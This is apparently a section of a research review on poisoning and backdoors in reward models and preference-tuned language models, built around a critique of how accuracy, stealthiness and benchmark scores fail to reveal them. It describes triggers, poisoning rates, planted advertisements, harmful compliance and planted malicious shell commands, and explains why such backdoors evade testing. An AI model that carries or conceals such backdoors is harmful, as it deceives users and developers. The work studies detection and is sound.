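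After three rounds of tuning with a positive slant, the models named the target in more than 95% of their answers for all six targets on HH-RLHF and for four of the six on SHP. Baumgärtner and colleagues concede that the attack can be "over-aggressive", because the name appears even where it is irrelevant to the prompt. Anyone who read a dozen answers would notice if they all named the same drug company. Attacks with a negative slant worked less well, and in five of those 12 cases no more than 3% of answers named the target in the intended way.

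The reward models' ordinary accuracy did not reveal how differently the attacks would affect the language models. On the SHP dataset, the reward models for the positive Pfizer and Coca Cola attacks were 72.7% and 72.6% accurate. Yet the language model tuned with the Pfizer reward model named Pfizer in practically every answer, while the one tuned with the Coca Cola reward model named Coca Cola in 7.6% of answers.

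A clean reward model did differ from the poisoned ones when Baumgärtner and colleagues used it to choose among the poisoned language models' answers. It seldom picked an answer that named the target until most of the answers did. A developer with two reward models trained on preference data from separate sources could look for such disagreements over the tuned model's own answers, which the held-out pairs do not contain.

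### Why accuracy in the low seventies leaves room for a fault

A reward model with 74% accuracy on 2,200 pairs contradicts the label on 572 of them. Many of these contradictions are harmless, since annotators often disagree in close cases, and Rando and Tramèr describe 73% as on par with the best results on their dataset. But the accuracy score does not distinguish close calls from real faults.

Suppose a fault makes the reward model misrank another 44 pairs, or 2% of the test. The number of errors rises from 572 to 616, and only about one in 14 of them comes from the fault. On a task where good models are right 99% of the time, the same fault would triple the errors from 22 to 66, and somebody would probably investigate.

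Accuracy in the low seventies is also easier to reach than it sounds. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that always choosing the longer answer, regardless of content, is 58.9% accurate on HH-RLHF and 62.3% accurate on SHP. Their reward models, both clean and poisoned, scored only 10 to 13 percentage points higher.

Measured accuracy also depends on where the test pairs come from. Researchers who plant the poison know which pairs are unaltered and can keep a clean test set. A developer who doesn't suspect poisoning will take the test pairs from the corrupted data. About 3% of Tern's held-out pairs would then be altered, with the sales pitch counted as the correct answer.

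Suppose two reward models are both right on 74% of the honest pairs. One has the backdoor, agrees with 95% of the altered labels and scores 74.6% overall. The other has no backdoor, agrees with 5% of the altered labels and scores 71.9% overall. The backdoored model would therefore score 2.7 points higher on the test. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* describes a similar effect in benchmarks whose labels an attacker has altered. If the output the attacker wants matches the altered label, the backdoor itself can raise the reported score.

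Some studies avoid noisy human labels by comparing a model's judgments with those of another model. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to grade answers from 1 to 5, much as a reward model does, and defined clean accuracy as the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini. An attacker wants that agreement to stay the same after poisoning. The measure can show whether poisoning has shifted the ordinary grades, but it can't reveal mistakes that both models make. Poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the grades it gave the attacker's own model, which put the trigger in its answers.

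### Benchmarks for reward models

Public benchmarks test a reward model on questions outside its training data. RewardBench appeared in 2024. Its successor, RewardBench 2, covers factuality, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", where several answers are equally good. In most RewardBench 2 items, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score about 25%.

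*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested four reward models on RewardBench 2 and Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. One was Rando and Tramèr's 7B model with 10% poisoning, and the other three were unpoisoned.

| Reward model | Harmlessness pairs, clean prompts | RewardBench 2, overall | RewardBench 2, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned 7B model | 73.9% | 41.8% | 71.8% |
| Skywork, 8B | 61.9% | 87.0% | 95.1% |
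| Skywork, 4B | 63.8% | 83.0% | 92.0% |
| Beaver, 7B | 53.0% | 27.8% | 35.1% |

The poisoned reward model has the highest accuracy on the harmlessness pairs, probably because it alone trained on little besides that dataset's preferences. A developer who picked a reward model by its accuracy on these pairs would choose the backdoored one.

On RewardBench 2, the poisoned model scores far below the two Skywork models but above Beaver, an unpoisoned model that its developers trained for safety, so its low score is not clear evidence of poisoning. It does best on safety and poorly on factuality (33.5%) and mathematics (19.1%), as one would expect after narrow training on harmlessness. Separating the effects of poison and narrow training would require a score for Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned 7B model, which the paper does not report. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a poisoned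 reward model with a matching clean one on RewardBench or RewardBench 2.

The paper reports attempts to repair the poisoned model. One used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Suppressing the features that the trigger had made unusually active corrected 95.1% of the rankings that the trigger had reversed. A simpler repair, which adjusted the internal activity directly, corrected only 0.8%.

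The successfully repaired model scored 41.3% on RewardBench 2, and the one whose backdoor still worked after repair scored 41.4%. Both repairs preserved at least 95% of the correct rankings on clean prompts, and the benchmark questions do not contain the trigger, so the overall score was unlikely to change much. Removing most of a backdoor's effect can therefore leave a broad benchmark score almost unchanged. The comparison does not show what poisoning did to the model during training, since both versions come from the same poisoned model.

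## Judged quality of the tuned model's answers without the trigger

Held-out pairs test a reward model on answers that other models wrote. The tuned model's own answers can get worse while the reward model's accuracy stays the same, so researchers also have a judge score them. The score covers only the quality the judge looks for.

### Harmlessness scores after reinforcement learning

Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned 7B reward models to tune language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tuned models answered the 224 test prompts once without the trigger and once with it, and a clean 7B reward model scored the answers for harm. Rando and Tramèr removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring, so any difference between a prompt's two scores came from the answers alone.

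In the unpoisoned models, reinforcement learning raised the scores well above those of the supervised models it started from, and adding the trigger word made no difference. In the poisoned models of both sizes, the backdoor appeared in the answers only at about 5% poison, and it was stronger at 10%. This threshold depends on the training. With 3% poison, a second pass of reinforcement learning produced a weaker backdoor, and poison about a single harmful topic produced one that worked mainly on that topic.

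The steady average score on prompts without the trigger shows only that the answers stayed harmless. The prompts come from the harmlessness data, so few of them resemble ordinary requests for help, such as how to remove limescale from a kettle.

Rando and Tramèr's published samples cover eight prompts, nearly all of them requests for help with something harmful. The two models with 10% poisoning gave 16 answers to the prompts without the trigger, and 15 consist of three dots. Of the 16 answers from the two unpoisoned models, nine are "Sorry, what?" and two are blank. In one conversation about sedatives, the user complains that the last answer broke off. The 7B model with 5% poisoning then suggests melatonin, while the unpoisoned 7B model asks for the user's name. The unpoisoned models were poor assistants on these prompts, so a poisoned model could match them without being very useful.

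Rando and Tramèr acknowledge the problem, describing reinforcement learning from human feedback as "a brittle process" that sometimes leaves a model giving very short, uninformative answers or very long ones. They had already added some of these failed outputs to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers. They think their main result still stands because the models did learn to maximise the reward. That is a fair defence of the claim that the backdoor works, but it doesn't show that the models give useful answers without the trigger.

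One of their experiments came close to testing this. They suspected that training for harmlessness alone might teach a model to abstain from answering, so they tuned a 7B model with 3% poison on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data. They again scored the answers for harm and found that the backdoor had not become more effective. They report no helpfulness score for this or any other tuned model.

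### Stealthiness in PoisonBench

Fu and colleagues compared poisoned models with clean ones on a larger scale. Their benchmark, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, covers 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They tuned each model with DPO on poisoned data and trained a clean counterpart with the same settings on unpoisoned data.

The benchmark has two types of attack. In content injection, the attacker wants the model to mention a particular name or subject (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) when the trigger is present. The poison makes up 3% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In alignment deterioration, the attacker wants the model's answers to become worse on one of four traits (helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following) when the trigger is present. The poison makes up 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset, which has separate ratings of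 each answer on these four traits.

For content injection, Fu and colleagues count how often the target appears in the answers:

$$\text{AS} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{SS} = 1 - \left|f_{\text{no trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}\right|$$

AS is the attack success and SS is the stealthiness score. The poisoned model mentions the target in a proportion $f_{\text{trigger}}$ of its answers when the prompt contains the trigger, and $f_{\text{no trigger}}$ when it doesn't. For the clean model, this proportion is $f_{\text{clean}}$.

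One attack made Qwen-1.5-14b mention Starbucks when a prompt contained the trigger. On the 8,552 test prompts, the clean model never mentioned Starbucks, and the poisoned model mentioned it in 8,340 answers when the trigger was present. Attack success is the difference between these two rates, 97.52%. Stealthiness is 100% minus the difference on prompts without the trigger. That difference was 0.37 percentage points, or about 32 answers that mention Starbucks, so the stealthiness score is 99.63%.

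The other 8,520 or so answers to clean prompts count as normal whatever they contain. Suppose a clean version of Tern never mentions the attacker's shop, and training has damaged the poisoned version so badly that it answers every clean prompt with three dots. The damaged model doesn't mention the shop either, so its stealthiness score is 100%. For content injection, a score of 99% shows that the advertisement rarely appears without the trigger, but it isn't evidence about how helpful the answers are.

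A high stealthiness score also does not show that a model has a working backdoor. The content injection attacks barely affected Yi-1.5-9b, with attack success averaging 0.67% over the four targets, yet its stealthiness averaged 99.43%. Qwen-1.5-14b, the most vulnerable of the 22 models, had nearly the same average stealthiness, 99.32%, with an average attack success of 81.90%.

### Leakage onto clean prompts

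Average stealthiness under content injection is above 98% for 19 of the 22 models. The exceptions are Llama-2-7b at 97.93%, Phi-2 at 97.31% and Llama-2-13b at 92.77%. Because the clean models almost never mention the targets, one can calculate the shares of answers that mention them from the scores.

| Model and target | Clean model | Poisoned model, clean prompts | Poisoned model, triggered prompts |
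|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14b, Starbucks | 0 of 8,552 answers | 0.4% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-13b, Starbucks | 3 of 8,552 answers | 16.3% | 25.3% |
| Llama-2-13b, Tesla | 4 of 8,552 answers | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| Phi-2, immigration | 10 of 8,552 answers | 7.1% | 8.9% |

In Qwen-1.5-14b, the trigger controls the planted behaviour almost completely. In the other three cases, much of the behaviour also appears in responses to clean prompts. Llama-2-13b mentions Tesla nearly as often without the trigger as with it, so the attack has produced something closer to a general tendency to advertise than a backdoor.

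This kind of leak is larger than the percentage scale makes it look. A stealthiness score of 83.76% for Llama-2-13b and Starbucks means that the poisoned model mentions Starbucks in about one ordinary answer in six, more than 400 times as often as the clean model does. Someone who read 20 ordinary answers would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention. A judge who scores each answer separately might still give most of them a normal mark, because a passing mention of Starbucks does little damage to an otherwise sound answer.

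Leakage also depends on what counts as a clean prompt. Fu and colleagues used an everyday phrase as the trigger and then tested six paraphrases of it that were not in the poisoned data. In the attack on helpfulness, the original phrase lowered Llama-3-8b's score by 48.0 points, and the paraphrases lowered it by 2.4 to 19.2 points. For Qwen-1.5-14b, the drops were 50.2 points with the original phrase and 3.9 to 29.2 points with the paraphrases. If users often type phrases with a similar meaning, the model will give them worse answers on prompts that are clean under a strict definition. The loss will barely show in results from a test set where such phrases are rare.

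### When the attacked trait is helpfulness

For alignment deterioration, the benchmark uses scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model that rates separate traits of an answer:

$$\text{AS} = r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{trigger}}, \qquad \text{SS} = 1 - \left|r_{\text{no trigger}} - r_{\text{clean}}\right|$$

Each $r$ is the average score for the attacked trait. If that trait is helpfulness, the stealthiness score measures how much ordinary helpfulness has changed. The content injection score cannot measure this.

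On UltraFeedback, the attack on helpfulness left the average score on clean prompts within 0.9 points of the clean model's in all 22 models, while the trigger lowered it by 21 to 58 points. The drop was largest for Llama-3.1-8b. Its clean version scores 64.1 for helpfulness, and its poisoned version scores within 0.3 points of that on clean prompts but about 6.4 on triggered ones. A developer who tested the poisoned version on 2,000 ordinary prompts, as Fu and colleagues did, would find it about as helpful as the clean one. These scores are much better evidence that poisoned models stay useful than a count of brand names is.

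The benchmark scores only the trait under attack, so when that trait is truthfulness, the stealthiness score does not measure whether helpfulness also changed. An average score can also stay the same while answers to some kinds of prompts get better and answers to others get worse.

The result does not hold on every dataset either. Fu and colleagues repeated the attack on HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7b, using DPO and four other algorithms that also learn directly from preference pairs. One of these, IPO, trains the model towards a fixed gap between the two answers to limit overfitting.

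| Algorithm | Drop in helpfulness with the trigger | Stealthiness, attack on helpfulness | Change in helpfulness on clean prompts | Stealthiness, attack on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.20 points | 87.68% | 12.32 points | 99.31% |
| IPO | 29.53 points | 78.64% | 21.36 points | 98.14% |
| rDPO | 37.74 points | 91.07% | 8.93 points | 99.10% |
| SimPO | 32.92 points | 91.46% | 8.54 points | 99.86% |
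| SLiC-HF | 37.31 points | 90.96% | 9.04 points | 99.75% |

Helpfulness on clean prompts differs from the clean model's by 12.32 points with DPO and by 21.36 points with IPO. For the same model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, the difference is 0.20 points. A developer who had a clean model for comparison would very probably notice the two larger differences.

A stealthiness score of 87.68% means that the poisoned models' helpfulness on clean prompts changed a good deal, but it doesn't show whether they became more or less helpful. The formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so a rise of 12.32 points and a fall of 12.32 points both give that score. Fu and colleagues do not list the underlying averages for this experiment, so the direction can't be determined from the published figures.

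Fu and colleagues call IPO the most resilient of the five algorithms because the trigger does the least damage to the model tuned with it. But that model also differed most from its clean counterpart on ordinary prompts, which are the ones nearly all users type.

### Win rates on triggered prompts

Fu and colleagues also tested whether content injection harms the rest of an answer. They call an attack localized if the model inserts the attacker's content, such as a mention of Starbucks, and otherwise answers as well as before. They gave three models 100 prompts and had GPT-4o-mini choose between each answer and the preferred answer in HH-RLHF. The poisoned models received triggered prompts, so the results describe their answers when the backdoor is active.

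| Helpfulness win rate over the reference answers | Clean model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 63% | 75% | 63% | 67% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8b | 71% | 56% | 54% | 49% | 53% |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 58% | 41% | 26% | 34% | 51% |

Qwen-1.5-14b's win rate falls from 58% to between 26% and 51%, depending on the target. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of almost ten points, so chance could explain the drop to 51% but not the drop to 26%. Phi-2's win rate does not drop with any target. This is weak evidence about how well a backdoor and good answers can coexist, because the attack on Phi-2 mostly failed. Even in the best case for the attacker, the model mentioned the target in fewer than 9% of triggered answers. Fu and colleagues observe that the most successful attacks tend to be the least localized.

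Llama-3-8b doesn't quite fit this pattern. The Tesla attack raised the share of triggered answers mentioning the company by only 5.6 points, yet the poisoned model's helpfulness win rate is 15 points lower than the clean model's. Either the poisoned training made answers to triggered prompts worse in some other way, or part of the gap is noise. Counting mentions would not have revealed the loss in quality in both cases.

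The win rate also depends on the choice of reference answer. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the poisoned models directly with their clean versions as well, so that 50% means equal quality. Against the reference answers, Phi-2 with the Trump attack had a harmlessness win rate of 66%, slightly above the clean model's 64%, but against the clean model its win rate was only 32%. For Llama-3-8b with the same attack, the helpfulness win rate was 54% against the reference answers and 20% against the clean model. Two models of different quality can both score well against weak reference answers, and a developer without a clean model cannot make the direct comparison.

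For content injection, PoisonBench shows that quality can suffer when the trigger is present and that the target seldom appears when the trigger is absent. It reports no matching win rates for clean prompts, so the helpfulness of these models' ordinary answers remains untested.

### A judge that rewards the fault

A competent judge of helpfulness would mark down the planted behaviours described so far, but could mistake other faults, such as unnecessary length, for quality. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues studied an attacker who wants a model to write longer answers. Many providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word), so unnecessary length costs money. The attacker can only swap the labels on existing preference pairs.

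LLaMA-7B was tuned for harmlessness with a poisoning rate of 5% and a common question word as the trigger. The tuned model was then tested on prompts with and without this word.

| Measure | Clean model, clean prompts | Poisoned model, clean prompts | Clean model, triggered prompts | Poisoned model, triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 62.3 | 71.1 | 65.3 | 80.8 |
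| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | – | 54.37% | – | 70.15% |
| Average score from a clean reward model | 2.32 | 2.02 | 3.57 | 3.49 |
| Answers that a moderation model rates as harmful | 8.49% | 14.26% | 1.87% | 2.61% |

The poisoned model wrote the longer answer on 70.15% of triggered prompts, and its answers to those prompts were on average about 24% longer. On clean prompts they were about 14% longer, so a good part of the behaviour also appeared without the trigger.

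When the trigger is present, the clean reward model's average score falls only from 3.57 to 3.49. This model scores harmfulness, and extra words are not harmful. Adding the trigger to every test prompt would therefore not expose the fault unless testers also measured length.

A judge of helpfulness could go further and reward the fault. Let $\ell$ be the share of prompts on which the poisoned model's answer is the longer one, and let $b$ be the probability that the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers. The poisoned model's win rate against the clean model is then

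$$W = \ell\,b + (1-\ell)(1-b)$$

A judge with no length bias has $b = 0.5$, which gives a win rate of 50% whatever the lengths. If the judge instead picks the longer answer 60% of the time, the poisoned model wins 54.0% of comparisons on triggered prompts, where $\ell = 0.7015$, and 50.9% on clean prompts, where $\ell = 0.5437$. If $b$ is 0.75, the win rates are 60.1% and 52.2%. In both cases, measured utility rises because the attack has made the answers longer, even though they are no better.

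The values of $b$ are invented, but a judge trained on HH-RLHF could plausibly prefer longer answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the longer answer in that dataset is usually the preferred one. However, the clean reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on harmlessness labels scored the longer answer higher in only 41.5% of test pairs, perhaps because a refusal is often the shorter and safer reply.

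Even with that judge, the score could rise for the wrong reasons. In a version of the attack without any trigger, the average answer grew from 63.1 to 85.6 tokens. The average score from the clean reward model rose from 2.54 to 2.69, while the share of harmful answers rose from 7.41% to 9.90%. The added length can be repetitive, as in one published pair of answers to a question about how to hotwire a car. Both models refuse, so a judge that checks only for safety would accept both answers. The clean model refuses in 88 tokens and suggests a towing service, while the poisoned model takes 136 tokens and uses the phrase "against the law" three times.

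Something similar may happen with planted advertisements. To prepare their poisoned data, Fu and colleagues had a language model rewrite good answers to include the target, which made them about a third longer. ArmoRM gave the rewritten answers that mention Starbucks an average score of 60.4, compared with 59.1 for the originals. The rewritten answers about immigration also scored higher, while those about Tesla and Trump scored somewhat lower. These scores can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the new content, but they do show that a respectable automatic judge may not penalize an irrelevant mention of Starbucks.

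In the last row of the table above, the share of harmful answers without the trigger rose from 8.49% to 14.26%, although the attacker had altered only pairs that contained the trigger. A developer who tested only the reward model would have missed this rise, because on clean test pairs the poisoned reward model ranked the safer answer higher 70.09% of the time, compared with 69.72% for the clean one. When Wang and colleagues chose the pairs to alter at random from those that suited the attack, the reward model's accuracy on clean pairs was again normal, at 70.05%, but 19.60% of the tuned model's answers to clean prompts were harmful. They conclude that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily lead to a safer tuned model.

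These figures seem to come from one training run per condition, so some of the rise may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, poisoning did affect behaviour on clean prompts in this case, and a moderation model could detect the effect without knowing the trigger.

### A harm rate under the name of utility

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors triggered by a kind of prompt instead of a fixed word. The models were meant to give harmful answers when an angry user asked for help with violence, and to behave normally otherwise. With 10% poisoning, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 85.6% of such prompts, even though it had not seen the test's angry phrases before.

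They report that the attack preserves "standard utility". They measure this by the unintended harm rate, the share of answers to supposedly normal prompts that GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, labels as harmful. A lower rate counts as better utility. They instruct GPT-4.1 to label an answer harmless if the model refuses, deflects or asks for clarification. The damaged version of Tern that answers everything with three dots would presumably get the best possible rate, 0%. One of the researchers checked 200 of GPT-4.1's labels and agreed with 98.5% of them, which supports using the labels to measure harm but not usefulness.

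The test set has 200 prompts, made up of 50 violent requests without the angry phrase, 100 ordinary requests for help, and 50 ordinary requests with the angry phrase added. Dutta and colleagues include the last group, which contains part of the trigger, to check that the angry phrase alone does not activate the backdoor. A single rate of harmful answers across all 200 prompts cannot show which group those answers come from.

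For Llama-3.1-8B at 10% poisoning, the unintended harm rate is 28.1%, or about 56 answers. Only 50 of the prompts are violent, so even if the model gave a harmful answer to every one of those, it must also have given about six harmful answers to people who asked for ordinary help. The true number could be higher, since the model probably refused some of the violent requests.

The main results compare the attack with other attacks, not with an unpoisoned model, so it is hard to judge whether 28.1% is normal. A comparison attack that uses one rare word as its trigger, as Rando and Tramèr did, produced a rate of 28.0%, so the new attack causes about as much unintended harm as the older one.

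Comparing poisoning rates suggests that poisoning does affect the model's answers without the trigger. When Dutta and colleagues raised the poisoning rate of the rare-word attack from 1% to 10%, the unintended harm rate rose by between 3.7 and 5.9 points in all six models they tested. A difference of this size on 200 prompts could be chance for any one model. Increases in all six are less likely to be chance, although the models share the same training data and may share its quirks.

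This contrasts with the steady harmlessness scores that Rando and Tramèr found on clean prompts. The two results need not conflict, since Dutta and colleagues tuned these models with DPO, counted harmful answers instead of averaging a reward, and altered only violent prompts. They had identified 8,578 such prompts in the training data, and a 10% poisoning rate means altering roughly half that number, which may leave a model with fewer correct examples of refusing violent requests. If that is the cause, the extra harmful answers should come mostly from the 50 violent prompts without the angry phrase, and separate rates for the three groups would show whether they do.

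## General ability benchmarks and what they show about poisoned models

A person or another model has to judge open-ended answers, and the result depends on the judge's preferences. If a benchmark has known answers, a program can count the model's correct answers, so the test is cheap to run and easy to repeat. Several poisoning studies report such scores as evidence that a poisoned model has kept its abilities.

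### Scores with and without poison

*Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024) offers the most direct comparison for preference tuning. Unlike the attack on Tern, its attack, PoisonedAlign, makes a model more likely to obey instructions that a third party has hidden in a document (prompt injection), and it does not depend on one secret word. The researchers tuned four open models with DPO on 1,000 preference pairs, once without poison and once with a poisoning rate of 10%, and ran both versions through three benchmarks.

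Two studies from 2026 compare clean and poisoned models at other stages of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* covers poison in the text a model first learns language from. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. Das and colleagues use a weaker baseline, the model before the tuning, as does *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*.

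| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring | Study, training and model | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | Right choice out of four | PoisonedAlign, DPO, Llama-3-8B | 63.4% | 63.6% |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | Right choice out of four | PoisonedAlign, DPO, Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 30.6% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | Right final number | PoisonedAlign, DPO, Llama-3-8B | 76.6% | 75.3% |
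| MMLU | As above | As above | Das and colleagues, supervised tuning and DPO, Llama-2-7B | 46% before tuning | Mostly within 5 points |
| MMLU, 5,000 questions | As above | As above | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, supervised tuning, Qwen2.5-3B | 61.3% before tuning | 63.6% |
| HellaSwag, ARC, PIQA and WinoGrande | Everyday reasoning and school science | Most probable option, averaged over the sets | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretraining, 4B model | 58.3% | 58.5% |
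| NL2SH-ALFA | Turning a request into a shell command | Right first token | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, same model after all later training | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Four mathematics sets, including GSM8K | School to competition mathematics | Right final answer | *Backdoors in RLVR*, reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU, GPQA and WebInstruct | Knowledge and scientific reasoning | Right answer | *Backdoors in RLVR*, reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.4% | 39.5% |
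| MBPP and HumanEval | Short programming tasks | Program passes its tests | *Backdoors in RLVR*, reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.3% | 40.9% |

Across the four models and three benchmarks in the PoisonedAlign study, the clean and poisoned scores never differ by more than 2.7 points. If the researchers used the full test sets, all 12 differences are smaller than the margin of error of a single score. Gemma's GPQA score fell from 20.9% to 20.2% after poisoning, and the other three models' scores rose by amounts that could be chance, although the paper describes the GPQA scores as consistently better. But poisoning substantially increased how often Llama-3-8B carried out the hidden instruction instead of the user's task, from 0.39 after clean tuning to 0.66 after poisoned tuning on a strict measure.

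Some of these normal scores are uninformative because the models did so badly even without poisoning. After clean tuning, Llama-2-7B scored 16.1% on GPQA and Falcon-7B scored 12.1%, although guessing among four options would give 25%. Both models must often have failed to produce an answer that the scoring program could read. Falcon's 26.4% on MMLU is close to guessing, and Falcon solved only 3.3% of the GSM8K problems. Poisoning could hardly lower these scores, so their stability is no evidence that it left Falcon undamaged.

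Das and colleagues conclude that their attacks largely preserve utility, since most of the MMLU scores are within five points of the original 46%. Five points is a generous limit, because the margin of error on all 14,042 questions is about 0.8 points. Guessing gives 25%, so a fall from 46% to 41% would erase nearly a quarter of the model's lead over guessing. A model tuned the same way on clean data might have lost as much, but the study compares the poisoned models with the original model.

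Small samples are another weakness. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports benchmark results for one model after supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. It kept more of its abilities than a model fine-tuned without the poison, and the researchers suggest that more varied training data may be the reason. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of almost ten points for a score near 50%, so the comparison could detect only a large loss.

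Many studies of preference poisoning, including those by Rando and Tramèr, Baumgärtner and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Dutta and colleagues, rely instead on the narrower measures already described, which would not detect a loss of arithmetic or general knowledge. *DPOison-VL* tests general ability in models that read images, using two sets of picture questions, VizWiz and GQA.

### Why the scores hardly move

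Public benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K have fixed wording that anyone can search, so an attacker can choose a trigger that appears in neither. The share of triggered prompts is then zero, and by the mixture formula the score depends only on the model's behaviour on clean prompts.

A one-letter answer leaves no room for a sales pitch even when the trigger is present, and in one common method of scoring the model never writes an answer at all. The program reads off the probability that the model assigns to each option and takes the highest:

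$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \pi(a \mid x)$$

Suppose Tern gets an exam question without the secret word and gives the right letter a probability of 60%, the other three letters 15%, 10% and 5%, and everything else 10%. With the secret word in the question, it begins a sales pitch 90% of the time, and all the other probabilities shrink to a tenth, leaving the right letter with 6% and the wrong ones with 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%. The right letter is still the most likely of the four, so the program marks the question as correct, even though a user who asked Tern the same question would get the sales pitch nine times out of ten.

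This method compares the options only with one another, so it doesn't detect any behaviour that takes probability from all of them equally. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* uses a version that also adjusts for option length to score HellaSwag, ARC, PIQA and WinoGrande. GSM8K, the programming sets and NL2SH-ALFA require a written answer. Tern would fail those if the prompts contained the secret word, but the published prompts don't.

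Other tests score longer, free-form answers. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum number of words. In MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model judges the answers. These tests measure behaviour closer to what preference tuning changes, so they have a better chance of detecting damage that spreads to clean prompts. But their fixed prompts don't contain the trigger, and a judge that favours long answers can hide the damage.

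Much of what MMLU and ARC test is knowledge from pretraining, which takes far longer than preference tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretraining the largest model took about 1,700 GPU-hours (4.5 days on 16 GPUs), while DPO took about three (25 minutes on eight). The KL penalty, or the equivalent term in DPO, also keeps the tuned model close to the original. Das and colleagues found that MMLU scores fell only slightly as they raised the poisoning rate from 5% to 100%, at which point every training example carried the attacker's message.

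Yet the lowest MMLU scores in that study came from one of its two versions of DPO, so preference tuning can change a knowledge score. The training settings may partly explain the low scores. Das and colleagues set $\beta$, the strength of the pull towards the starting model, to 0.01 and used a learning rate of 0.00005. The DPO stage in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used a $\beta$ of 0.2 and a learning rate one fiftieth as high. Das and colleagues did not test this explanation and instead point to how their training answers were put together.

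A near-perfect score can also hide a loss of ability. The strongest models now solve nearly all of GSM8K's problems, and a slightly damaged model will probably still solve the easy ones. The test lacks the harder problems where such a model would fail first. GSM8K and MMLU therefore no longer distinguish a good frontier model from a slightly worse one.

General ability benchmarks still distinguish between the small open models that most poisoning studies use. The four models in the PoisonedAlign study have clean scores of 26.4% to 63.4% on MMLU and 3.3% to 76.6% on GSM8K. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, five models have clean averages of 21.3% to 68.5% on the mathematics sets and 15.0% to 45.8% on the programming sets. WinoGrande is of little use for models of up to 4 billion parameters, because those in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* score near chance on it.

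A benchmark can clearly distinguish models by ability and still fail to detect poisoning. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B scores 73 points higher than Falcon-7B, but the clean and poisoned versions of Llama-3-8B differ by only 1.3 points.

### Poison that enters during pretraining

The models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* operate a computer by writing shell commands. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web text, of which the poison made up at most 0.1%. All later training used clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO on 9,369 pairs about safety, and reinforcement learning on shell tasks. The attacker wants the finished model to write a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

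This shows whether clean preference tuning removes an earlier backdoor and whether ability scores reveal one, although it is not preference poisoning. The figures below are averages over three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, with the more effective of two triggers and the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

| After this stage | Triggered prompts with the planted command in at least one of 32 answers | Share of all answers to triggered prompts | Share of answers to clean command requests |
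|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 0.0% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 48.3% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 0.0% |

The backdoor is weak after pretraining, probably because the model has not yet learned the format of a conversation. It emerges with supervised fine-tuning, and DPO leaves it almost unchanged.

Ability scores did not reveal the poisoning at any stage. After pretraining, the poisoned models' average over the multiple-choice sets was within one point of the unpoisoned model's at all three sizes. On the command-writing test, poisoned and unpoisoned models performed about equally well after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. At the end of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models got the first token right in 67.2% of cases and the whole command in 11.5%, compared with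 64.6% and 11.9% for the unpoisoned model. The test has only 300 prompts, so its margin of error is about five points for the first token. The normal variation between clean runs is also unknown, because there was only one unpoisoned run per size.

The 0.0% in the last column comes from those same 300 command requests. The researchers also removed the trigger from the prompts for one of their attack tests. Some models still wrote the planted command in up to 0.06% of answers, and up to 1.0% of the prompts produced it at least once in 32 attempts. At the 0.06% rate, a tester who collected one answer to each of 300 such prompts would have about a 16% chance of seeing the command at least once. A rate of zero in a test of this size therefore does not rule out rare leaks.

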